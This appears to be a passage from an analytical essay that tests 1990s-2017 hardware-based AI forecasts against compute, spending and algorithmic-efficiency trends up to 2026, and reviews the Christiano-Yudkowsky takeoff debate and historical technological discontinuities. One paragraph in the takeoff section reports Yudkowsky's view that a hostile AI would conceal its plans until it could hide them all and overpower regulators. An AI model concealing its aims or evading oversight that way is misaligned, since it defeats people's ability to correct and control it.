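The hardware scores depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 prices. It does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. That matches Moravec's estimate for the brain, but it is a hundredth of Drum's and a two-hundredth of Kurzweil's from 1999. Moravec's forecast succeeds on speed but not on memory. He believed a computer needs about one megabyte of memory for every MIPS, and therefore 100 million megabytes to match a brain. The card has about 32,000 megabytes, roughly one 3,000th of that.

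For larger machines, whether Drum's forecast holds depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips costs roughly half a million dollars and does about 18 petaflops in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. By that measure, Drum's million-dollar brain-equivalent computer arrived early. In the 64-bit arithmetic engineers use to rank supercomputers, the same server does about 0.3 petaflops, and his forecast will almost certainly fail. The largest supercomputer of late 2024, El Capitan, did 1,700 petaflops even in 64-bit arithmetic, 170 times Drum's estimate for a brain.

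Moravec's robot forecasts are the clearest case of hardware arriving without the expected ability. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected a thousandfold increase in computing power within a decade to make reptile-like robots possible. Computing power grew roughly on schedule, but the robots did not appear. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he moved the date to 2010, when he expected machines with the processing power of a lizard, 20,000 MIPS, to dust, carry packages and take out the garbage. Ordinary computers passed 20,000 MIPS long ago, but nobody could buy such a robot in 2010, and one that does all these chores reliably in any home is still not a common purchase.

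He had said in that article that it would count against his argument if robots still lacked some human or animal skills once they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. Household work now looks like such a skill, unless his estimate of that power, based on the retina, was too low.

Forecasts for language and reasoning erred the other way, by expecting too little progress. If Drum's 2017 schedule refers to home computers, its three-year doubling time gives them about a hundredth of a brain's computing power in 2025, which matches the graphics card. Drum expected no more than the first visible progress at that stage. By December 2026, AI models could hold fluent conversations, write working software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Their developers achieved this by training them for months on many thousands of chips and running them in data centres,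 so the power of a home computer was the wrong thing to measure. Moravec had also expected machines to master research mathematics well before conversation, which he placed among the last skills they would gain, but they became good at conversation first.

Moravec's advice to researchers has held up better than his predicted dates. New Savanna (2026) quotes a computer-vision researcher who spent months at Oxford designing clever methods by hand. In early 2021, a simple system with far more training compute beat them. The researcher soon discovered that Moravec had made the case for computing power in 1976.

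The dates forecast for full human-level AI have not yet arrived. Given what AI models can already do, Drum's date of 2045 now looks more likely to be too late than too early, at least for mental work. Muehlhauser gave no date, but his warning about hardware has held up in both directions. Household robots came later than the computing power Moravec thought they needed, and fluent conversation came while home computers still had a hundredth of the computing power Drum estimated for the brain.

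## Whether computing power kept doubling, 2005 to 2026

Home computers fell short of Drum's forecast mainly because their computing power stopped doubling as quickly as he expected. From the $1,000 graphics card of 2013 to the RTX 5090 of 2025, computing per dollar grew roughly sixteenfold after inflation. That is four doublings in twelve years, while Drum's rate of one every 18 months would have produced eight. His first premise, that computing power doubles at a constant interval, also failed for the largest AI models, because the computing power developers put into them grew far faster than he assumed over the same years.

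### Moore's law and the end of faster clocks

Moore's law concerns the number of transistors, the tiny switches on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast a slower pace of one doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's B200 of 2024, which joins two pieces of silicon in one package, has 208 billion. That makes 26.4 doublings in 53 years, or one every 24 months.

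More transistors don't always make a chip faster, but for about thirty years they did, because of a second regularity called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Smaller transistors switched faster and ran at a lower voltage, so designers could pack in more of them and raise the clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second, without making the chip hotter. Intel's desktop processors went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3,800 in 2004. Then designers could not lower the voltage any further, because very small transistors leak current even when they are off, and faster clocks would have overheated the chips. The fastest desktop processors of the mid-2020s run at about 6,000 megahertz, which is less than one doubling in two decades.

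From about 2005, designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. This does little for an ordinary program, in which each step waits for the one before, but it greatly speeds up the training of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers and can be shared among thousands of processors. Drum was right in 2017 to expect parallel machines to keep providing the computing power AI needed after single processors stopped getting much faster.

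Growth in transistor counts has slowed at times too. Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, quotes Intel's former chief executive as saying in 2015 that "our cadence today is closer to two and a half years than two". Hartmann argues that everything that grows exponentially meets a limit, so AI will follow a sigmoid and flatten out near human level. Thomas Larsen replied in the comments that he also expected a sigmoid, but one that levels off far above human level. Nothing grows forever, but Drum's argument only requires growth to last until the threshold, so the dispute is over whether the limit or the threshold comes first.

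For the chips that AI developers buy, the current rate is close to Drum's. According to *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, which means a doubling every 21 months. But performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years with one big change of generation are a weak basis for a forecast to 2045. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an older rule of thumb of about 30% a year, or a doubling every 32 months. Both rates are slower than the one-year doubling time that Kurzweil saw at the end of the 1990s and expected to keep shrinking.

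### Training compute takes another path

In May 2018 OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Doubling every two years would have multiplied it by about six over the same period.

In *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018), Ryan Carey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that the compute a dollar could buy was doubling only every 14 to 42 months, four to twelve times more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Developers made up the difference by spending more, so the cost of the largest run must have been rising six- to ninefold a year. Carey concluded that even companies the size of Google and Amazon could sustain that increase for only a few more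 years.

The old pace of growth in training compute ended even sooner. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, published in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which was published 31 months earlier. At the old pace, compute would have grown more than 400-fold in that time.

Carey's colleague Ben Garfinkel drew a gloomier lesson in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018). Researchers already knew roughly how much AI had improved since 2012. If that improvement had taken 300,000 times as much compute, he reasoned, each doubling had improved AI less than they had supposed. This doesn't necessarily follow, because ability depends on both compute and the quality of the methods. Learning that AI had used more compute could mean that the methods were worse than people thought, or that the machines were more able than they looked. In 2018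 nobody could measure ability well enough to tell which was true. Garfinkel and Carey also expected the doublings to slow soon, and they did, but AI then improved more visibly than before.

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, the group that became Epoch AI, found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that training compute had doubled about every 20 months until 2010, much as Moore's law would suggest, and about every six months afterwards. The trend therefore bends upward even on a logarithmic axis. Growth sped up because researchers found that neural networks performed better with larger training budgets, and companies began to supply them. Someone extending the hardware trend in 2009 could not have foreseen this change.

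Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Training compute grew 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. It grew only 2.8-fold a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, doubling every eight months, because that period includes the pause before 2020. Companies have become secretive about their models, and Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025.

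### One year's growth as a product

Training compute is the computing a dollar buys, multiplied by the dollars spent per day and the number of days. Epoch AI reports that the cost of a leading training run rises 3.5-fold a year. Part of that increase comes from longer runs, which Epoch AI estimates have been growing 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Spending per day therefore grows about 2.5-fold a year (3.5 / 1.4).

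| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.58 |
| Spending per day of training | 2.5× | 1.32 |
| Length of the training run | 1.4× | 0.49 |
| Product | 5.2× | 2.38 |

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days at $1 million a day. A year later it trains the next one for 140 days at $2.5 million a day, so the cost rises from $100 million to $350 million. Each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much computing, so the new model gets 5.2 times the compute. Less than a quarter of the doublings come from better chips, and the rest come from spending more per day and training for longer.

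Run length is the factor closest to its limit. Chips and methods improve while a run is under way, so a developer who trains for too long ends up behind a rival who started later with better ones. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). It attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs, more than the fifth that the table implies.

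| If | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| all three factors keep growing | 5.2× | 5 months |
| runs stop getting longer | 3.7× | 6 months |
| and spending grows by 70% a year | 2.5× | 9 months |
| and spending grows by 3% a year, like the economy | 1.5× | 19 months |

The doubling time in the last row is close to Drum's 18 months. Training compute would double about that often if developers could no longer raise their budgets faster than the economy grows, and if chips kept improving as they have since 2023.

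### Money, power and building time

In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI expected yearly investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies were increasing their investment by about 70% a year and were already spending most of their operating profits on it.

A few developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples, they double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% after five. After that, they can keep quadrupling only if the whole industry does. Even with better chips, investment would have to more than double every year. If it started at 1% of world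 output, it would reach 100% in less than seven doublings. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

AI developers' spending had not slowed by late 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But the computing power that chip manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

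Electricity supply is harder to increase than spending. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use roughly twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. New sites have to wait for grid connections, and power equipment is scarce. There is also a shortage of capacity for chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit.

Doubling in five years is growth of about 15% a year. But OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 the year after. Its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, so computing power per watt rose by about a third a year. A company can triple its power use every year only while it uses a small share of the electricity supply.

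Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between deciding to build a cluster and finishing it. This would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The delay matters most if investors want to see what one cluster achieves before they pay for one ten times larger. In that case, compute can grow at most 3.2-fold a year with a lead time of two years, and 2.2-fold with three years.

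These lead times may be overestimates. The same article gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have computing capacity equal to 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest data centre in late 2026.

### Methods that need less compute

Developers also need less compute each year for a given result. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this gain in algorithmic efficiency by placing 179 models on a single scale of test performance. They then assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F as

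C = k ln F + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, where the methods stay the same and the compute varies. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) each year, which is about six.

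That estimate is uncertain. One generation of Llama models gives a fourfold gain, another fivefold and the third twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain why they differ. Their full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. Each value of k is based on four models, and all twelve models come from one company.

Under the formula, fivefold annual growth in compute should raise the score by 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 a year, and better methods should add 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues measured directly for leading models. On these figures, slightly more than half of the progress comes from methods. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses a larger share, perhaps 60% or 80%.

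A direct experiment found a much smaller gain. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

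Their models were tiny, and they tested only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many new methods help little at that size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. It might save 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but be four times as efficient as the old design at 10²⁵. The small experiment and the sixfold estimate could then both be roughly right. But training compute and algorithmic efficiency would not be independent, since some of the efficiency gains would appear only as training compute grew.

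In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of the compute used to train them had typically been too high. Kaplan was replying to a proposal by his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss (a model's error in predicting text) to set shared limits on AI development.

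*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reported a clarification that the figure includes training after pretraining. The figure covers only "most" models, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov thought the largest Claude models had probably used more. He had estimated that one generation of Claude Opus used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and now had to lower his estimate.

Even with that exception, some of the leading models of 2026 used less than a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4 had a year earlier. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training run of mid-2026 would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI's trend also depends partly on outside estimates for closed models. If those estimates are too high for recent models, training compute has grown less than fivefold a year, and better methods account for more of AI's progress.

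Some of that credit may belong to a different use of compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet. They had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvement came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, as do the experiments needed to develop new methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

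### What a slowdown would do to AI timelines

If compute matters that much, slower growth should delay AI. This is one of the main reasons Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, expected a longer wait than most people in the industry. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives his median estimate for the full automation of remote work as about 20 years away. Past abilities arrived along with enormous increases in compute, and such increases can't continue at the present pace far beyond 2030. If AI hasn't reached the threshold by then, each later year brings fewer doublings and a smaller chance of reaching it.

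Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks that human-level AI needs more training compute, and spreads the probability evenly over the next ten factors of ten. Fivefold annual growth covers 0.7 of a factor of ten each year, so the chance of crossing the threshold is 7% a year. If that pace continues, the probability reaches 50% in early 2034. If growth instead drops at the end of 2030 to 1.5-fold a year, the last row of the earlier table, the chance falls to under 2% a year and the probability doesn't reach 50% until late 2042.

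The slowdown moves the median more than eight years later, but 28% of the probability still falls in the four years before the slowdown. If Erdil is right, there is less reason to worry about the 2030s but just as much reason to worry about the 2020s. Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation in a debate published in November 2026.

AI methods could keep improving after growth in compute slows. Epoch AI expects no "wall" in 2029, since flat spending would still add chips for years and researchers can train new models with a fixed amount of compute. Kaplan's account makes continued progress more plausible, because a slowdown in compute would hurt a developer less if its progress came mainly from methods.

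However, researchers test methods by running experiments on the same chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats growth in compute as the cause of both better methods and larger models. It measures an AI's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given probability, based on how long the task takes a human. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Given a forecast of OpenAI's compute, the model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time will arrive seven years later than the existing trend suggests.

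Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a milder formula, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling the compute for experiments while keeping the same staff makes progress 1.9 times as fast. If compute stays flat, this formula gives steady progress, whereas in the time-horizon model progress stops. The two models differ in whether discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. If they do, a laboratory needs ever more experiments to keep the same pace, and Erdil's argument is strong. We can't yet tell from the history of AI, because compute for research has never stopped growing for long.

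AI might also do enough of the research to make up for scarce computing power, or enlarge the economy that pays for computing power. Either would weaken Erdil's argument only if it happened before the slowdown began.

### Raw and effective computing power

With training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year and doubles every two and a half months. Drum's last thousandfold step, from a thousandth of the threshold to the whole, then takes two years instead of fifteen. Using the range that Ho and colleagues give for algorithmic efficiency, the step could take anywhere from 15 months to more than four years. The argument that AI can look weak until shortly before it is strong therefore still holds when progress is measured in effective compute, and the transition is shorter.

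The date is now harder to forecast. Drum could carry his forecast from 1940 to 2025 because one rule covered the whole period. Growth in computing power now has several sources, and each will stop for a different reason. Better methods also lower the amount of raw compute that a given ability requires. Multiplying the current rates is a reasonable way to forecast 2028, but a forecast for 2040 also requires estimating how much investors will spend, how fast utilities can build and how many good ideas remain. None of these has a record like that of transistor counts.

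Accurate measurements of computing power can still mislead people about AI progress. Most of Anthropic's models in 2026 used far less training compute than Grok 4, which set the record in 2025, so someone who tracked only those figures could easily have concluded that progress had stalled.

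## The dispute over sudden and continuous progress since 2018

A forecast made by multiplying growth rates can't show a sudden jump. Since 2018, AI researchers have argued about whether AI will improve steadily as it nears human ability or jump past it. They call this transition "takeoff". In a slow takeoff, AI visibly changes the world for years before it outdoes people at everything. In a fast takeoff, it goes from useful tool to overwhelming power within months, days or less.

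### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued for slow takeoff in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. A worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will usually build it first. Christiano thought a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much. Weaker systems would therefore transform the economy before the strongest ones arrived.

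Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows by about 3% a year and doubles in 23 years, while doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. If successive doublings take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, takeoff is slow by this test, and people get several years of extraordinary growth as a warning. If growth stays at 3% until AI doubles the economy in a year, takeoff is fast, because output rose by only 13% over the previous four years. He put the chance of a slow takeoff at about 70%.

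History mostly fits the slow pattern. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for times when world output doubled in some period without first doubling in a period four times as long. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. But estimates of output that long ago are little better than guesses.

Christiano admitted that nuclear weapons were a large exception. He thought the best argument for a jump was that only people have science and industry, although chimpanzee brains are built much like theirs. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so an AI at a comparable stage should already be worth a great deal.

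### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the essay line by line in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano for about two hours. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is the fullest record of the dispute. Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has forerunners, but denied that a forerunner with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. As an example, he asked which cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and did a tenth of its business.

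His main analogy was the nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of these that go on to split another atom. Suppose two piles each start with a thousand neutrons, and their factors differ by a fifth of one per cent, at 0.999 and 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first pile almost certainly has no neutrons left, while the second has about 22 million.

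In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts points out that Yudkowsky's analogy is about a single pile changing quickly from inert to highly reactive, not about the enormous power of nuclear bombs, though people often confuse the two. The AI equivalent would be a system whose improvements to itself lead to more improvements than it started with. Once past the threshold, the pile's reaction doubles steadily, like Drum's lake, every 693 generations. The abrupt part is the change from shrinking to growing, which Drum's lake never goes through.

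Yudkowsky also read the chimpanzee comparison differently. Relatively few new genes turned an ape into a human that could do a vast range of things no ancestor had done. Small changes to a mind can therefore make it much more general, whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano's reply explains why AI might take a smoother path, but it doesn't show that AI will.

Economic output might also not reflect AI progress until very late. Yudkowsky noted that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it. A smarter AI would shorten this years-long process by only hours. He expected output to grow at its normal rate until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the regulators, at which point, in his view, everyone would die. An AI with hostile aims would make the change more surprising, because if it could conceal only 95% of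 its plans, it would have a reason to wait until it could conceal them all.

### Where the two disagreed in 2021

Christiano's best argument in the exchange was about when AI takes over AI research. If human researchers need a year to double what AI systems can do, AI that needed ten years to do the same would add little, but AI that needed one year would already contribute as much as people do. He asked why AI should overtake people only when it could double its capability in ten seconds, rather than when it was about as fast as they were. If a later system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and the explosion would have started with the earlier system.

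Christiano therefore expected that AI would at some point double the pace of the whole field. The pace might double again six months later, and again three months after that. If the first doubling took twelve months, the whole series would finish within 24 months. Christiano too was predicting an explosion, but one with a visible run-up of a year or more.

Yudkowsky did not think "as fast as the humans" meant anything definite. He asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what anyone would put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress.

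They also disagreed about whether heavy investment would prevent sudden jumps. Christiano expected companies to be investing trillions of dollars in AI by then, so that any cheap and valuable improvement would already have been made. He argued that jumps like AlphaGo's in Go happen when a large laboratory enters a field where only a few programmers had been working. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers and the builders of the first nuclear pile had worked in small parts of very large fields, and that trillions spent on AI in general would not guarantee that anyone had spent much on the idea that turned out to matter.

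This is a weakness in Christiano's case, though it has become less serious. Developers now spend billions on training AI and compete closely, so it is harder for one of them to get years ahead with a method that the others could also use. All of them could still be overlooking something.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to agree on a bet and failed. Christiano proposed betting that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely. But Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended first. World output was still growing by about 3% a year in 2026, so neither would have won yet.

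Christiano made one prediction that we can check. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, would soon earn under $10 million a year and then double its income annually. That gives at most $160 million in 2025. In December of that year, Anthropic announced that its programming tool Claude Code, after six months on general sale, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Income grew much faster than Christiano guessed, though programmers had already been paying for weaker AI assistants for years. Yudkowsky had said he would not be surprised by a massive leap or by five years of stagnation, which allowed for almost any outcome, so he can't claim much credit for being right.

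### Jumps in the history of technology

Both men appealed to history, and each chose his own examples. AI Impacts tried to collect examples more systematically. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and measured each discontinuity by how many years ahead of trend the progress arrived.

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called discontinuities of ten to a hundred years moderate and longer ones large. They called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no reasonable extension of it would have reached the new level.

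Twenty of the 38 trends contained a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and fifteen contained one equal to more than a hundred years. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | Date | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
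| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
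| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | temperature of superconduction | 140 |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reported that the trends studied averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, a given trend has about a 2% chance of such a jump in the next twenty years. Even so, these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the average trend, and Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are something like an upper limit for technology in general.

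The jump in explosives is the largest in the table. Between the invention of gunpowder and the Second World War, the best explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. That is two doublings in roughly a thousand years, or one every 500 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a further eleven doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at that rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gives a figure of about 7,000 years. Other reasonable ways of drawing the earlier trend give more than 3,000 years.

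Explosive power per dollar did not jump in 1945, even though the new weapon changed warfare at once. In 2014 dollars, building one more bomb of that type cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison understates the cost of TNT weapons because it leaves out casings and fuses. Both sides can use this example, since Christiano predicts smooth progress in what people get for their money, and Yudkowsky argues that the world can change abruptly anyway.

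On the most natural reading, telecommunications performance improved smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) tracks the data a line carries per second multiplied by the distance it can carry it, from the telegraph of 1840 to the optical fibre of 2015. Growth was already speeding up before fibre, and a curve that allows for this shows no jump of ten years or more. A simple exponential curve would put fibre 27 years ahead of the trend. The data also omit the best late copper cables, which early fibre probably beat by a factor of two at most, or about six years of progress. AI Impacts has since warned of uncorrected errors on the page, though it doubts that they affect the conclusion.

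The choice of curve matters just as much for the *Great Eastern*. Its 400-year lead shrinks to 11 or 13 years if ship sizes were already growing faster than exponentially. Whether progress counts as a jump therefore always depends on what somebody expected. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Yudkowsky's similar point that progress may look gradual to people who later learn which quantity to graph, even if it did not look gradual to anybody at the time.

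Some of the jumps came from steady progress reaching a threshold. Aeroplanes gained speed and range year by year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic until its range reached about 1,600 miles. By 1919 planes were several times as fast as ships, so a single flight quadrupled the speed record for crossing the ocean. Someone plotting the range of aircraft could have predicted the jump. Yudkowsky's case for AI has the same form if some combination of ordinary improvements lets a system do research entirely on its own.

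The study gives Christiano's side more support for quantities that engineers were directly trying to improve. Eleven of sixteen trends in features of products, such as the size of a ship, had a jump of over a hundred years of progress. None of the six trends that roughly measured how well a product did its job had one. Only two trends came from AI, the ratings of chess programs and the error rates of image-recognition programs, and neither jumped by as much as ten years. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts concludes that no argument it has seen gives reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are rare, but it still calls the question open.

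### Newcomen and Watt

In *The AI Revolution Is Coming*, published in Mother Jones in October 2017, Drum compared mocking AI's mistakes to laughing at Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, which was inefficient and often broke down. The mockery seemed fair for three or four decades, because people tinkered with steam engines and "they didn't really get much better". Then James Watt came along, and the Industrial Revolution followed.

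Engineers measured a pumping engine by its duty, the weight of water it lifted one foot by burning a bushel of coal. According to *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, a nineteenth-century work, fifteen Newcomen engines near Newcastle averaged 5.6 million pounds in 1769. The older engines in Cornwall reached about 7 million, and Watt's engines reached 17 to 20 million, nearly three times as much.

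Watt's gain came mainly from condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which kept the cylinder hot. Newcomen's engine sprayed cold water into the cylinder at every stroke to condense the steam, then burned coal to reheat the cylinder.

But John Smeaton had already improved Newcomen's design between 1770 and 1772, as *Smeaton vs Watt* (Masterton, 2024) recounts. His changes to the proportions and workmanship raised the duty by 40 to 50%. Smeaton reckoned that Watt's engines did twice the work of his own, so a buyer with the best Newcomen engine gained a factor of two from Watt. The rest of the threefold gain came from improvements that Drum left out.

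By AI Impacts' method, the size of Watt's jump depends on the assumed earlier trend. A doubling of duty equals 70 years of progress if duty had been growing by 1% a year, but only about 13 if engineers could have repeated Smeaton's gain roughly every seven years. Newcomen's engines pumped out mines from the beginning and improved slowly until someone saw why they wasted so much heat. On either estimate, then, this was not a case of steady doubling over many decades with no useful result until the end.

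The steam engine comparison therefore supports a different conclusion from the lake comparison. An observer in 1750 could not have counted the doublings left before Watt's condenser, because nobody was partway to the idea. The history of steam shows that a poor machine may be one invention away from a good one, but it can't be used to predict when that invention will come. For many poor machines it never came, and we remember Newcomen partly because Watt later improved his engine.

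In the same post, Drum wrote that the growth of digital intelligence was exponential and had at last become visible, which repeats his lake analogy. He may have meant the steam engine example only to show that present failures prove little, and it works well for that purpose. But it cannot also support his timetable, because steam took decades to spread even after Watt and did not overtake water power in Britain until after the Industrial Revolution.

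### Why Drum's argument needs no jump

The water in the lake doubles at regular intervals, so the crossing time is short even though there is no discontinuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* likewise distinguishes AI progress that breaks with its trend from progress that is fast but continuous. People who defend or attack Drum by arguing about jumps often miss this distinction.

If the AI Impacts study had found no jumps at all, that would not have weakened Drum's argument, and it would have made his first premise, that computing power grows at a constant rate, slightly easier to believe. But smooth progress can also be slow. A trend that doubles every twenty years has no jumps either, and it would take about two centuries to reach a threshold a thousand times its current level.

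If jumps are common, and each year there is a 1% chance that somebody fills the lake overnight, then the chance of its filling that way within fifteen years is 14%. That chance is the same for a person who sees a thousandth of a lake in 2010 as for one who sees a gallon of water in 1950, so measuring the water or counting doublings would not help to estimate it. Frequent jumps would be a good reason to think AI might come early, but that reason is unrelated to Drum's.

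The two arguments connect only if a jump requires a certain amount of computing power, as the first flight across the Atlantic required a certain range. Steady growth would then bring the jump closer, and Drum's picture would be half right. The computing power would arrive on schedule, and the ability would appear all at once near the end of that schedule. Abrupt rises in scores on single tests sometimes look like small examples of this.

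### Davidson's model of AI doing the research

The assumption of constant doubling also fails if AI speeds up its own development. Tom Davidson built the most detailed model of this in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He used it to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them.

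Davidson first estimated how much more effective compute the later AI would need. His estimates ranged from one to nine factors of ten, with about four most likely. He then assumed that investment would grow slowly at first and faster once investors realised what AI could do. As AI improves in the model, it takes over more of the work of designing better methods and chips, which increases effective compute and produces better AI. He ran the model many times with different assumptions and got a typical answer of about three years. He expected AI far beyond human ability within a year after that.

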